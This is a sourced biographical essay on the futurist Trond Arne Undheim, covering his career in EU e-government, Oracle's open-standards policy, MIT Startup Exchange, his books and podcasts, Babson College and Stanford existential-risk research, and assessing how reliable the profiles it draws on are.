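# Trond Arne Undheim: a professional biography

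## Education and career in outline

Trond Arne Undheim is a social scientist, futurist and author. He took his doctorate at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, Norway. He then worked on electronic government for the European Commission and on standards policy for the software company Oracle. Later he taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded a company, Yegii. From 2022 to 2024 he studied existential risk at Stanford University.

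Undheim's job title at Stanford included both existential and systemic risk. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Systemic risk arises from the connections between parts of a system, through which one failure can spread to the rest. The textbook case is a bank failure that causes other banks to fail. His earlier work on government computing and standards concerned interoperability, the ability of different computer systems to exchange data and use what they receive. The European Commission's *Speakers 2025*, a page of conference biographies, describes the aim as making digital public services interoperable across levels of administration, sectors and national borders.

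### Dating the posts

Most accounts of Undheim's career are short profiles on the websites of employers, booksellers, podcasts and magazines, and they list his posts without years. The exception is IndustryWeek's *Trond Undheim*, a contributor's profile in a manufacturing magazine, which dates the Stanford post to 2022–2024.

Undheim's list of books gives the best evidence for dating his other posts. The Atlantic Council's *Trond Undheim* calls *Future Tech*, published in 2021, his "next book", so the biography was written before the book came out. It describes him as a former director of MIT Startup Exchange, senior lecturer at MIT's Sloan School of Management, executive at Oracle and at the advertising group WPP, and EU national expert. He had therefore left all of those jobs by 2021 at the latest. Future-Proof Your Career's *Shaping the future with Trond Undheim*, an interview page dated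 13 November 2020, is consistent with this, describing him as a "civil servant, lecturer, start-up wrangler, founder, author, and podcaster".

The order of Undheim's earlier jobs is inferred from how his biographies list them. Stanford CISAC's *Trond Arne Undheim*, his staff page at the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation, lists his past employers as MIT, WPP, Oracle and the EU, and the Atlantic Council biography gives the same sequence. Futurized's *Trond Arne Undheim*, on his own podcast site, also puts MIT before Oracle and Oracle before the European Commission. If these lists run from newest to oldest, he worked first at the Commission, then at Oracle, WPP and MIT. That order is plausible, but the lists could just as easily be ordered by prestige, and the place of WPP is the least certain.

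| Post | Role | Dates the sources support |
|---|---|---|
| NTNU | Doctorate | Year unconfirmed; probably the early 2000s |
| University of California, Berkeley | Visiting research associate | None; possibly during the doctoral research |
| European Commission | National expert for e-government | Over by 2021 (Atlantic Council) |
| Oracle | Director of standards strategy and policy | Over by 2021 (Atlantic Council) |
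| WPP | Executive, exact title unknown | Over by 2021 (Atlantic Council) |
| MIT | Senior lecturer at Sloan; director of MIT Startup Exchange | Both over by 2021 (Atlantic Council) |
| Yegii | Co-founder and chief executive | Under way by 2021 (Atlantic Council) |
| Atlantic Council | Nonresident senior fellow | Under way by 2021, since ended (Atlantic Council) |
| Tulip | Ecosystem evangelist | Overlapped with Stanford (Stanford CISAC); end unclear |
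| Stanford | Research scholar | 2022–2024 (IndustryWeek) |

A national expert at the Commission is normally an official on loan from a national administration. A research scholar at Stanford holds a research appointment, often for a fixed term, but is not a professor. The Atlantic Council is a Washington think tank that works on international affairs, and its nonresident senior fellows are outside affiliates who write and comment under its name while earning a living elsewhere. Tulip sells software for running factories, and an "ecosystem evangelist" there promotes the company's technology to partners and customers.

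A few roles appear in only some of the profiles, without dates. Futurized mentions foresight work (the systematic study of possible futures) at the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public body that advises Norway's parliament and government. Alibris' *Trond Undheim*, a bookseller's biography, lists Hitachi Ventures as a former employer. Several other profiles name him as a venture partner at Antler, which invests in young companies.

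### The doctorate

The Atlantic Council biography gives the subject of Undheim's NTNU doctorate as "the future of work and artificial intelligence and cognition". The same phrase appears in Hsu Untied's introduction to a podcast interview, *Trond Undheim, Futurist, Scholar, Author, Entrepreneur*, and in the "About me" text of *Trond Undheim* on Reedsy, a site for authors. Stanford CISAC and IndustryWeek use a shorter version without "cognition".

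Neither the thesis nor a catalogue entry for it has been found, so its title, department, year, research question and findings are unconfirmed. Undheim is not among the 81 numbered entries in *Disputasar*, a list of doctoral defences at NTNU's Department of Interdisciplinary Studies of Culture, which houses a centre for the study of technology and society. His absence is evidence against a defence in that department after 21 November 2003, when the list begins, but he may have defended earlier or in another department.

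His research at about that time is better documented. *Getting Connected* (Undheim, 2003), an article on interview methods published in *The Qualitative Report* in June 2003, draws on a study of "the situated nature of high tech practices", that is, how people do technical work in particular places and circumstances. For that study Undheim interviewed knowledge workers, experts and chief executives of high-tech companies in the United States, Italy and Norway. He also drew on an earlier project on regional innovation in Norway and Great Britain, which he had written up with Thorvik in 1998.

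The high-tech study was probably Undheim's doctoral project, but this is an inference, because the article's abstract and acknowledgements do not call it that. Undheim thanks Knut H. Sørensen of NTNU and Claude Fischer of Berkeley, and the later biographies name the same two universities. He also says that a grant from the Research Council of Norway made the project possible. The grant came from a programme called SKIKT, whose full name, given in Norges forskningsråd's *Ny teknologi og samfunnsendring*, translates as "social and cultural preconditions for ICT" (information and communication technology). SKIKT did pay for doctorates at NTNU. Spilker thanks the programme for a doctoral stipend in *Den store oppdragelsen*, a thesis on the growth of commercial internet services in Norway.

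According to a short biography from NTNU, Sørensen trained in applied physics, took a doctorate in organisation studies, and founded the university's Centre for Technology and Society with Håkon With Andersen. He became a professor in the Department of Sociology and Political Science in 1993 and moved to a chair in science and technology studies in 1999. An acknowledgement in an article does not establish that he supervised Undheim, but if he did, the doctorate could belong to sociology as easily as to the interdisciplinary department.

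Undheim most likely received his doctorate in the early 2000s, and 2002 is a reasonable guess. The 2003 abstract cites a 2002 work by Undheim that could be the thesis, although the citation gives no title. The SKIKT grant does not narrow the date much. The Research Council set up a successor programme in 2002, but Spilker, who had SKIKT money, did not defend until April 2005.

The article gives more detail about method. Undheim begins by arguing that textbooks on interviewing offer little to researchers who want to question powerful people, because they neglect both how to gain access and how such interviews differ from others. He makes a similar complaint about science and technology studies, the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Scholars in that field regularly interview scientists, engineers and policy-makers, but he finds that they don't discuss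 access, with one notable exception, a 1995 work by Traweek.

Undheim thinks access is never settled. A researcher who has secured a meeting with a chief executive can still lose the person's cooperation halfway through, and has to keep earning it. He therefore recommends that interviewers improvise, moving between the methods of a journalist, a therapist and an investigator. The abstract covers how to study high-tech elites, but not what the study found about their work.

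"The future of work" is a loose but defensible label for this research, which concerned knowledge workers and the firms that employed them. "Artificial intelligence" is harder to support. The term does not appear in the abstract or among the article's six keywords, which are interviewing, elites, access, modus operandi, interview literature and knowledge. That is only weak evidence against the label, because an article about interviewing can leave out most of a thesis. Still, the datable profiles that mention artificial intelligence come from about 2020 or later, well over a decade after the research. The label may be a fair description of an older project in current terms, or it may exaggerate the link between a study of high-tech work and a subject that became fashionable later. Only the thesis could settle this. Until it is checked, the safest description is a doctorate in social science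 from NTNU, probably on high-tech work and the people who do it.

The Berkeley visit is even less well documented. The Atlantic Council and Hsu Untied both list Undheim as a visiting research associate there but give no year or department. The thanks to Fischer, a sociologist, suggest the sociology department, and the American interviews may date from the same stay.

### How far to trust the profiles

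The Atlantic Council, Hsu Untied and the speakers' agency Speakers Inc, in its *Trond Arne Undheim*, all credit him with having "helped launch over 50 startups". Because the wording is identical, each organisation probably received a biography from Undheim and printed it with light changes. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for the figure, which is likely a single claim by Undheim himself. The Atlantic Council version does not name any of the startups or specify how he helped them.

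The profiles also go out of date, because nobody has much reason to correct them. A copy of the Stanford CISAC page stored in January 2025 still listed Undheim as a research scholar, after the end date in IndustryWeek. The magazine is probably right, although a staff page would normally deserve more weight than a contributor note because it comes from the employer. IndustryWeek's profile is more recent than the staff page's biography, since it includes a 2025 book, *The Platinum Workforce*, that the staff page lacks. Another version of IndustryWeek's *Trond Undheim* describes him as a former research scholar, as does *Trond Arne Undheim* on ERE, a website for recruiters. Other evidence of the post also fits IndustryWeek's dates. Undheim introduced a Stanford study on his podcast in February 2023, and the last journal article on the CISAC page is from February 2024. The appointment could have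 run for some months into 2025, but the simpler explanation is that nobody updated the page.

The Atlantic Council has changed the heading of its page on Undheim to "Former Nonresident Senior Fellow", but the biography below it predates the publication of *Future Tech*. The page gives no dates for the fellowship. A bookseller's biography, Alibris' *Trond Arne Undheim*, describes the portfolio as artificial intelligence, the future of work, data ethics, emerging technologies and entrepreneurship. Stanford CISAC listed the fellowship as current, and Speakers Inc listed both it and the Stanford post as current as late as June 2026. Both, like Hsu Untied, also omit "senior" from the title, which understates his position.

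The conflict over Tulip is harder to resolve. Stanford CISAC listed him as working at Tulip while he was at Stanford. The Alibris biography treats the Stanford post as current but describes him as "formerly" with Tulip. Both IndustryWeek profiles treat his time at Stanford as over, yet still print "Ecosystem Evangelist at Tulip" under his name. Either he left Tulip and returned, or one of the two publishers had an outdated line. ERE doesn't mention Tulip and introduces him as chief executive of Yegii.

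Sources also differ on small facts. The Atlantic Council biography describes Yegii as a search engine for professionals, Speakers Inc calls it an "insight network" and Alibris calls it a consulting firm. The company may have changed its business, or the description may just have changed with the audience. IndustryWeek credits Undheim with seven books. The six on the Stanford CISAC page plus *The Platinum Workforce* make seven, but the same page links to an interview about another of his books, on eco-effectiveness, which would make eight.

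## Open standards at the European Commission and Oracle

Undheim worked on government computing first at the European Commission and then for Oracle, which sells software to governments. Open standards were the main link between the two jobs. A standard is a technical specification that lets products from different makers work together, for example by defining how a file stores a page of text. An open standard is a published specification, developed in an open process, that anyone may implement. People in the software industry disagree about whether it must also be free of royalties, the fees patent holders charge for the use of their inventions. Undheim addressed this question while at Oracle.

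### E-government at the Commission

The Commission has limited power over how national governments run their computer systems, so its e-government unit relied heavily on persuasion. In *eGovernment strategy across Europe*, Blakemore (2006) describes the Commission as "binding" together national and local strategies, partly by spreading good practice between countries. Undheim's documented role in this was editorial. He and Blakemore edited the unit's series of short "think papers", which includes that paper, and were also series editors for the Commission's *A Handbook for Citizen-centric eGovernment* (2007).

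The think papers carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own, so they indicate what the unit was discussing, not what Undheim believed. Blakemore's main complaint is that governments had concentrated on producing online services and paid too little attention to how people used them. He cites a British welfare department whose call centres answered only 84% of calls in 2005–2006, and puts much of the blame on the 55 telephone numbers callers had to choose from. He also doubts that a reform that works in one country will work in another. Estonia moved very fast, but its foreign minister attributed this partly to the country's size. French officials had little sympathy for management ideas popular elsewhere.

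In a 2008 study of good practice in e-government, published under his own name, Undheim put open standards among his top seven recommendations. An administration can borrow a neighbour's solution only if their systems can exchange data, which is much easier when both follow a specification that no supplier or single government controls.

Undheim stayed connected to this work after leaving the Commission. The European Journal of ePractice (2011), published by a portal the Commission had created for sharing good practice, lists him as editor-in-chief, and the European Journal of ePractice (2012) still listed him in September 2012. He was still at Oracle in December 2010, so the editorship probably overlapped with his job there.

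### The Oracle post and blog

Undheim was Oracle's director of standards strategy and policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He most likely moved there from the Commission between December 2007, the date of the Commission handbook that credits him as an editor, and October 2008, by which time he was blogging for Oracle. He may have left the Commission before the handbook came out, so the month of the move is uncertain, but there is very little doubt that the Commission job came first.

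StandICT.eu's *Dr. Martin Chapman, PhD*, a profile of a later holder of the post, describes the work as promoting Oracle's policies on open standards and dealing with EU institutions on technical subjects. Undheim's duties were probably similar. In March 2009 he commented on draft advice to governments written by a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. The draft urged governments to use open standards and gave X.509, a standard for digital certificates, as its example. In a comment quoted in the group's reply (Alonso, 2009), Undheim objected that few officials would have heard of X.509 and proposed replacing it with a general list of the characteristics of open standards from Harvard's Berkman Center.

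His blog, *Trond's Opening Standard*, ran on Oracle's website with a notice that the views were his own. Undheim (2008), in *Does an Invite-only Event Make e-business Standards Visible?*, reports on a Geneva conference about making standards for electronic business more widely available. The organisers had made it invitation-only, and about 50 people sat in a room that he thought could hold 300. He found this strange and wrote so, with some jokes about the delegates' beards. (He also mentions in passing that his doctorate was called *What the Net Can't Do* and dealt with the impossibility of simulating presence, which the later profiles leave out.)

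Standards bodies were charging for copies of their standards, which limits who can read them. In the entry, Undheim considered three other ways to pay for the work and saw a difficulty in each. Sponsors would want something in return, membership fees would fall mostly on large companies, and government funding might let governments decide on standards that, in his view, the whole market should drive.

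### Two tests of openness

Also in October 2008, Undheim and Jochen Friedrich of IBM published *The Momentum of Open Standards* in the European Journal of ePractice. Undheim may already have been the journal's editor, which would make publication there weaker evidence that the paper was independently reviewed.

The paper came out while the Commission was rewriting the European Interoperability Framework, its guidance to public administrations on making services work across borders. In a draft dated 15 July 2008, the Commission invited comments until mid-September and planned to settle the text with member states in September and October (European Commission, 2008). It did not finish until December 2010.

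Undheim and Friedrich judge a standard's openness by how it is made and on what terms it may be used. According to CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, some standards bodies held that "open" described only how a standard was developed, not the terms on which it was available. On that view, a specification could be open even if every user had to pay for it, provided that all interested parties had been able to take part in writing it.

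The tests can give different results, as with the paper's two examples, the document formats PDF and ODF. Adobe designed PDF alone and published the specification in 1993, so other companies could write software for it, but Adobe alone decided how it would change. PDF did not become an international standard under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) until 2008. ODF, the format used by the free office program OpenOffice, went through a committee at the industry consortium OASIS and became an ISO standard in 2006. For most of its history, PDF did much better on terms of use than on how it was made, yet it was far more widely used than ODF.

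That history partly supports the paper's best-known claim, that openness "cannot be declared and introduced by decree". No government made PDF common or persuaded Adobe to publish it in 1993. But two formats are a small sample, and ODF could equally support the opposite argument, that a format open from the start can still struggle against an established competitor unless governments and other large buyers insist on it.

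### The dispute over royalties

According to Updegrove's *EC Takes One Step Forward, Two Steps Back in Openness* (2010), the first version of the framework, from 2004, counted a standard as open only if the holders of any patents in it made them irrevocably available without royalties. Everyone also had to be free to copy, distribute and use the specification for no fee or a nominal one, and there could be no constraints on its reuse.

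The main alternative is licensing on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The patent holder may charge, but has to offer a licence to everyone at a reasonable price. Makers of commercial software can usually add the fee to their price, but the same fee can shut out some suppliers of open source software, which anyone may copy, change and pass on. Open source developers often do not know how many copies exist and have no sales from which to pay a fee on each one. Some open source licences also forbid passing the program on if a fee is due on each copy.

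One objection to a royalty-free rule is that patent holders should be paid for their research, and may keep their best technology out of a standard that earns them nothing. According to Updegrove, some vendors of proprietary software had the more immediate worry that charging a royalty could exclude a standard from government tenders. The framework's drafters replied that royalties might make dealing with the government too expensive for some citizens, and that standards with royalties could help entrench dominant vendors.

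Undheim and Friedrich's test about terms of use suggests a similar reply, because it focuses on who can implement the standard rather than on what the patent holder has earned. This seems a good answer where the state is the buyer, because a citizen who has to file a form in a particular format cannot choose another government, and the patent holder can still charge private customers. It answers the worry about research less well, since a company that expects most of its income from public contracts may well contribute less.

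Both authors worked for companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Oracle and IBM competed with Microsoft, whose formats dominated office software, and rules favouring open formats would have made it easier for governments to buy from Microsoft's rivals. NZOSS's *The Momentum of Open Standards*, a note from New Zealand's open source society that shares the paper's title, warned readers who meant to cite the paper to expect "vested interest" counterclaims. It added that the authors' employers appeared in the PDF but not on the journal's front page. The paper is better read as the position of two companies than as neutral research, though their interest does not make its argument wrong. Oracle also sold proprietary software and held patents, so it did not stand to gain from every kind of openness.

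### The proposals of March 2009

Five months later, in a presentation to the Commission, Undheim went beyond persuasion and asked for a framework directive, checks on public procurement, and a royalty-free default in the next version of the European Interoperability Framework. A directive is a law that requires every member state to achieve a stated result, so he seems to have asked for the sort of decree that the paper had dismissed.

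The two positions are fairly close, though they don't fit perfectly. A government cannot make a standard open by declaring it so, but it can decide which standards it will pay for, for example by making royalty-free standards the default. Patent holders could still charge, public buyers could go elsewhere, and exceptions would be possible where no suitable royalty-free standard exists. Procurement checks would test whether officials were following the policy, without dictating how engineers write standards.

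The directive is harder to reconcile with the paper. If it only required public bodies to consider openness when buying software, Undheim could have supported it without changing his position. If it defined in law which licences count as open, it would come very close to introducing openness by decree. It would also fit poorly with the blog entry, in which he had worried about governments deciding on standards. The setting may partly explain the difference. The joint paper needed wording that people at both IBM and Oracle could accept, whereas he could use a presentation to the Commission to ask for particular measures.

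### What the Commission adopted in 2010

The Commission moved away from the 2004 rule in stages. A leaked interim draft replaced the sharp definition with an "openness continuum", which ran from published specifications that anyone could reuse to undocumented proprietary ones. Each administration was to choose its own place on the continuum. The head of the responsible unit confirmed to Out-Law News that the draft was genuine.

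The final text, the European Commission's *European Interoperability Framework (EIF) for European public services* (2010), appeared on 16 December. It restored a definition but dropped the royalty-free requirement, and it replaced the 2004 term "open standards" with "open specifications". Under this definition, a specification is fully open only if all stakeholders have the same chance to contribute to it, the process includes public review, everybody can study it, and patent holders license their rights on FRAND terms or royalty-free, "in a way that allows implementation in both proprietary and open source software".

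The definition covers both of Undheim and Friedrich's tests but omits the default Undheim asked for in 2009. How much of the old rule it gave up depends on the clause about open source. FSFE, which campaigns for free software, interprets the clause in *Assessing the new European Interoperability Framework* as allowing FRAND only where the terms are compatible with free software. ECIS, an industry group in Brussels, points out in *European Commission milestones toward a digital future* (2011) that some open source business models cannot bear royalties. If the clause protects those models too, FRAND licences that charge a fee will often fail the test, and much of the old rule survives in practice. Much less of it survives if the clause requires only that some open source product could pay the fee.

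Under the framework, administrations were to "prefer" open specifications but could use less open ones if no open one existed or if those available did not meet their functional needs. *European Interoperability Framework 2.0*, a blog post by a former Danish official who had worked on the 2004 version, called this a loophole that still let an authority insist on Microsoft Word. The software company Red Hat welcomed the policy as a whole but wrote that lobbying by proprietary vendors had "watered down" the definition of open specifications.

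Undheim was among the more satisfied. The Danish post quotes him calling the document "pretty impressive" given the lobbying and the delays. He scored it like a young wine, at 85 to 88 out of 100, which was generous given that he had asked for a royalty-free default 21 months earlier. He may have been comparing the text with the interim drafts, some of which, according to FSFE, did not define an open standard. The same post quotes another favourable view from Graham Taylor, chief executive of the advocacy group OpenForum Europe, who expected the framework to help public authorities escape dependence on a single vendor.

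Undheim added that the results would become clear only in implementation. Less than two years later, the EU passed a law on standards, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). To be identified under the regulation, technical specifications in computing must be available for licensing on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, and patent holders can decide whether to license their patents for free.

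## MIT, Yegii and work as a futurist

Undheim worked at the European Commission from 2004 to 2008 and at Oracle from 2008 to 2012, according to his speaker's biography in MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *2017 MIT Startup Ecosystem Conference*. By the end of 2016 he had taught at MIT's business school, founded a company called Yegii and taken charge of an MIT programme that introduces start-ups to large companies. The same biography lists his doctorate as "Multidisciplinary Technology Studies" and doesn't mention artificial intelligence (AI), so the AI label in his other profiles is probably a later addition.

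### Teaching and matchmaking at MIT

Undheim taught global economics and management as a senior lecturer at MIT's Sloan School of Management, according to Futurized. Senior lecturers at MIT are not on the path to a permanent professorship. He had left the post by October 2016, when Xconomy's *MIT Accelerator STEX25 Launches With Five Boston-Area Startups* called him a former senior lecturer. There is no good record of which courses he taught.

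His next job at MIT is much better documented. MIT has long had an Industrial Liaison Program, which gives member companies access to MIT researchers. According to the 2022 MIT News article *MIT Startup Exchange*, those companies increasingly wanted to meet start-ups too, because large firms no longer relied on their own laboratories for new technology. MIT set up Startup Exchange in 2014 to arrange these meetings.

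A start-up qualifies through a link to MIT, usually a founder who studied or works there or a licence for MIT technology. It normally sells to other businesses and has a product that customers can try. Staff then look for a member company with a matching need and arrange a private meeting. They also run demo days, at which start-ups give very short talks, and forward companies' requests for help with particular problems. MIT Corporate Relations' *Impact Report FY25* (2025) counts 388 meetings between start-ups and companies in the year, from a portfolio of more than 800 start-ups. The 2022 article gave a figure of close to 600 a year, so the programme may have become less busy since Undheim's time, or MIT may have changed how it counts meetings.

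Undheim's main addition was STEX25, an accelerator for 25 start-ups at a time, which opened in October 2016. MIT staff nominated the start-ups, and the programme gave them priority when a member company asked whom to meet. Unlike most accelerators, STEX25 had no offices, gave no money and took no shares. Undheim told Xconomy, "We make introductions, but we're not part of the deal in any way."

The best example of a result predates STEX25. In 2015 Startup Exchange introduced Shell to Akselos, an engineering simulation company with fewer than 20 employees, and the two later signed a three-year agreement. In the 2017 MIT News article *STEX25 strengthens collaboration between startups and industry*, the founder of Relativity6 credits the accelerator with the company's move from retail into insurance. Relativity6 sold software that predicts which lapsed customers will come back, which insurers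 could also use. These success stories come from MIT and don't include the number of introductions that produced no result, so they are evidence that the method can work but not of how often it does.

In 2017 MIT News reported that the Startup Exchange database contained "more than 1,500" start-ups. Babson College's *Trond Undheim, PhD*, a biography from a later employer, makes a larger claim, crediting Undheim with having "connected over 1,500 MIT-affiliated startups with 250 global corporations". Start-ups could be in the database without having met a company, and at 600 meetings a year it seems unlikely that every one got a meeting.

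The claim in the Atlantic Council biography that he helped launch over 50 start-ups is harder to check. If they were MIT companies he worked with through Startup Exchange, they already had a product, so "launch" would overstate the help they received. He could also have helped other start-ups through his own business.

Babson's profile of Undheim and several others call him the "inaugural" director of Startup Exchange. MIT's articles confirm that he was its director in 2016 but not that he was the first. Nothing contradicts the claim, and the programme was only about two years old then.

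In April 2018 he explained the MIT model to a Norwegian audience. His slides, *Endringssjokk* ("change shock"; Undheim, 2018), divide companies' involvement with MIT into two periods, 1948–2015 and 2016 onwards, and list a focus on the 25 best start-ups among the ways companies take part. The second period begins in the year his own accelerator opened, which makes the accelerator look a little more important than it was. He attributes MIT's success to critical mass, physical closeness and trust built up over a long time. These are hard to copy, but he told the audience that NTNU could become a world leader by taking a few steps.

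### Yegii and other business roles

Yegii started in 2013. Inex One's trade directory, *Inactive expert networks*, describes it as an expert network combined with a self-service search engine. Expert networks charge clients, often investors or consultants, for conversations with industry insiders. According to the directory, Yegii went inactive in 2015 and planned to relaunch in 2019–2020.

That timing fits the MIT job. Undheim took on Startup Exchange at about the time the business went quiet and planned to revive it at about the time he left. He speaks of seven years at MIT, which would end in 2019 or 2020 if he arrived soon after Oracle. The company kept some presence in between, since MIT still listed him as its founder in 2017 and his 2018 slides carry its copyright notice.

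The profiles' different labels for Yegii fall into a rough order. "Search engine" dates from around 2020, and an older Alibris profile calls it an "AI-enabled tech insight platform". A later Alibris profile, written during his Stanford years, calls it a foresight consultancy. In 2025, Babson College's *Babson Appoints Undheim, Davenport to Leadership Roles with Metropoulos Institute* called it an "insight network", as MIT had eight years earlier. Yegii most likely set out to sell access to experts and searchable knowledge, then came to depend more on Undheim's own advice. Without figures for customers, staff or revenue, it is hard to tell how much of a business it was at any stage.

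The sources give little more than titles for his other business posts. The Atlantic Council confirms that he was an executive at WPP but doesn't describe his work there. Kogan Page, one of his publishers, lists him as a venture partner at both Hitachi Ventures and Antler. Venture partners usually find and advise companies for an investment firm without being full members of it. Babson still listed him at Antler in 2025. MIT's 2017 biography also lists him as managing director of Tautec, a consultancy.

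Undheim's connection with Tulip goes back to Startup Exchange. Tulip's chief executive, Natan Linder, told MIT News that the programme had introduced the company to BMW and Porsche, among others, and had given it credibility early on. In his 2018 slides, Undheim presented Tulip as a success story and claimed that its apps had cut a biotech company's training costs by 57%. He later became Tulip's lead ecosystem evangelist, according to Stanford CISAC, and wrote a book with Linder.

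### The forces of disruption

In *Future Tech*, Undheim (2021) sorts the causes of change in an industry into technology, policy, business models, social dynamics and the environment. He argues against technological determinism, the belief that technology by itself drives social change. On its page for the book, the publisher Kogan Page gives Google Glass and Amazon's Fire phone as counterexamples, because both were new technologies from rich companies and neither changed its industry.

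Two of the forces come from Undheim's own career. Nasni Consultants' *New book cites 4 forces to create disruption* reprints an interview in which he credits his work in government and standardisation with teaching him how regulation can help innovation, and his time at Sloan with convincing him that a business model "makes or breaks businesses overnight". He describes social dynamics as the correction people make when they decide whether a new thing works for them and whether to tell their friends about it.

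The book's introduction applies the scheme to the coronavirus pandemic. The first cause was environmental, because an animal carried the virus. The effects then moved into society as the disease spread from China to Italy, the rest of Europe, Iran, the United States and Brazil. They reached science and technology after that, when laboratories around the world began work on vaccines. Undheim's point is that technology came last, as a response. A fuller version would add policy, since governments closed borders and ordered vaccines in advance, and business models, since shops and restaurants had to find ways to sell to people at home.

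The example begins with the environment, the force that Undheim most often leaves out. The publisher's page and the interview both list four forces. The first chapter's title names five, but the environment is the only one without its own chapter. Undheim defended the shorter list by saying that "four is a simple enough concept that everyone can remember". That simplicity is useful in a presentation, but someone using the four-part list in 2019 would have had no heading that covered a pandemic.

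The scheme is of doubtful use for prediction. In *Future Tech*, Undheim promises scenarios, descriptions of how events might unfold, and writes that futurists have wisely stepped back from prophecy. Yet Kogan Page advertises the four forces as a way to anticipate which technologies will stick, and forecasts that by 2030 "an elite set of knowledge workers enabled by robotic AI" will lead the global labour force. Undheim himself said that AI, blockchain, robotics, synthetic biology and 3D printing would dominate the decade. AI was a good choice, but blockchain has so far mattered much less outside finance. The forces don't seem to have helped him distinguish the two in advance, and it is hard to see how they could without a rule for weighing one force against another. They are more useful as a checklist for avoiding a focus on technology alone.

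No independent review of *Future Tech* has been found. The Norwegian bookseller Akademika quotes praise from the British peer Lord Clement-Jones and from Soumitra Dutta, a management professor at Cornell, but these are endorsements, which publishers collect to promote a book.

### Augmented Lean and The Platinum Workforce

*Future Tech* is one of Undheim's eight books. The others are *Leadership From Below* (2008), *Disruption Games* and *Pandemic Aftermath* (both 2020), *Health Tech* (2021), *Augmented Lean* (2022), *Eco Tech* (2023) and *The Platinum Workforce* (2025).

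*Augmented Lean*, written with Linder, is about factories. Lean manufacturing is a way of running production that removes wasted time and materials, and "augmented" means giving workers digital tools that extend what they can do, rather than replacing them through full automation. ERE gives the subtitle as "a human-centric framework for managing frontline operations". Tulip sells software for frontline operations, so both authors had a commercial interest in the book's argument. The argument may still be right, but that interest makes outside opinion more valuable, and no independent review of this book has turned up either.

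*The Platinum Workforce* (Anthem Press, 2025) extends the subject to work in general. Undheim argues that AI is changing jobs faster than schools can update their courses or employers can retrain their staff, so people need a new set of twelve skills, which he calls "Human+". They include working with AI systems, systems thinking, hands-on technical skill, staying steady under constant change, and mediating between human and machine decisions. Another is an "interoperability mindset", which applies to people a term that described computer systems in his work at the Commission and Oracle. It means the ability to adapt across tools, teams and technologies.

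The book received an independent review from Catherine Dock, a training consultant, in the trade magazine *Training Journal*. She explains that Undheim describes a series of future roles, many of which do not exist yet, and covers the purpose of each, how to learn it, how to teach it, and what harm it might do. She liked the case studies and plans to give the book to her children. She has mild reservations, seeing "an undeniable amount of guesswork" in the predictions and expecting resistance in fields such as law to make the change uneven.

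The publisher calls the choice of the twelve skills "research-backed" and says they determine who adapts and who thrives. Supporting that claim would require comparing people who have the skills with people who don't, and neither the publisher nor Dock mentions such a comparison. The emphasis has also changed since 2021. *Future Tech* expected knowledge workers to lead the labour force, but in Dock's reading, white-collar workers, a similar group, now face the most radical change. Both can be true if the elite is small, but then the forecast is much less optimistic for everyone else.

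### Podcasts and columns

Undheim had started the podcast *Futurized* by 2020, when Futurized described it as a "bi-weekly" interview show about how AI, blockchain, robotics and other advanced technology affect society. His guests are mostly founders, executives and authors. Interviews run to 45 minutes or more, and in some episodes Undheim introduces his own work without a guest. Episode 86 came out early in 2021 and episode 147 that November, so "bi-weekly" must have meant nearly twice a week. The pace probably fell later, because ERE's 2026 profile credits him with just "200+" interviews in all.

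Episode 86, *Future tech as a disruptive force*, is a fair sample. Undheim summarises a chapter of his book between clips from earlier guests. Tom Ryden, who runs the robotics organisation MassRobotics, describes warehouse robots that carry whole shelves to the person packing an order, so nobody has to run around the building. Otkrist Gupta, a data scientist at the lender Lendbuzz, says a company may have to explain a decision that it cannot trace through a neural network, the technique behind most current AI.

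Undheim's own remarks about AI are more practical. He thinks that even experts can follow only a few new technologies closely, and that within the decade keeping up will require a "man-machine system". He has software select material from publishers he has already chosen, then sorts the terms it finds under the forces of disruption. In the reprinted interview he went further, predicting that algorithms would eventually help with nearly every human decision, "but perhaps not replace it".

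He also said in the episode that science and technology would probably change more in the next ten years than in the previous 30 to 50, but that a few things might take much longer to change, including the speed of creating "suddenly needed vaccines". The book's pages date from November 2020, and regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines the following month, about a year after the first known cases.

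The second podcast, *Augmented*, covers industrial operations, according to OODA Loop's *Trond Undheim on the Future of Technology*, so it overlaps with his work for Tulip. The number of episodes is unclear.

Undheim has written columns throughout this period. While he was at Sloan, MIT News noted one for Cognoscenti, the opinion site of the Boston radio station WBUR, in which he compared starting a company to being a parent. In both, he set rules and then had to question the assumptions behind them. He later wrote about manufacturing for *Forbes*. By 2026 ERE listed him as a regular contributor to Apolitical, GovInsider, IndustryWeek and *Psychology Today*, which suggests that he writes more for officials and managers than for engineers. IndustryWeek lists his current subjects as workforce transformation and systemic risk.

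### Babson College

In 2025, after his years at Stanford, Undheim became the first executive director of the C. Dean Metropoulos Institute for Technology and Entrepreneurship at Babson College, a business school near Boston. The institute's job is to bring more technology, especially AI, into the teaching of entrepreneurship. His plans included more AI courses, some technology in every course, better biotechnology laboratories, and AI tools for student start-ups.

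He told Babson Thought & Action's *Babson Levels Up* that he wanted to raise technological literacy across the college by one standard deviation. He described this as everybody moving up "one significant step" and didn't name a test, so the target is best taken as a figure of speech. Taken literally, it would require the average student to reach a level that only about one in six now exceeds, if literacy follows a bell curve.

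In the same interview he concluded from his study of risk that the challenges had grown too large for any government to plan its way out of, and that "only entrepreneurship can get us out of this". This is quite a change from 2009, when he asked the Commission for a directive, and from 2021, when he gave policy equal standing with technology and listed five roles for government, including risk taker and protector. Perhaps he meant only that governments cannot plan the solutions in detail, which would fit his earlier doubts about letting them choose standards. But as he put it, the claim leaves little room for problems that no company can profit from solving, which include many of the worst risks.

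It is unclear whether he still holds the Babson post, which the 2026 profiles at ERE and IndustryWeek both omit. According to ERE, he also advises start-ups, including the education company Answerr.ai.

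## Existential risk research at Stanford

At Stanford, Undheim was a research scholar in "Global Systemic Risk, Innovation, and Policy". He worked for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of faculty and students who study dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. His post was at CISAC, the university's security centre.

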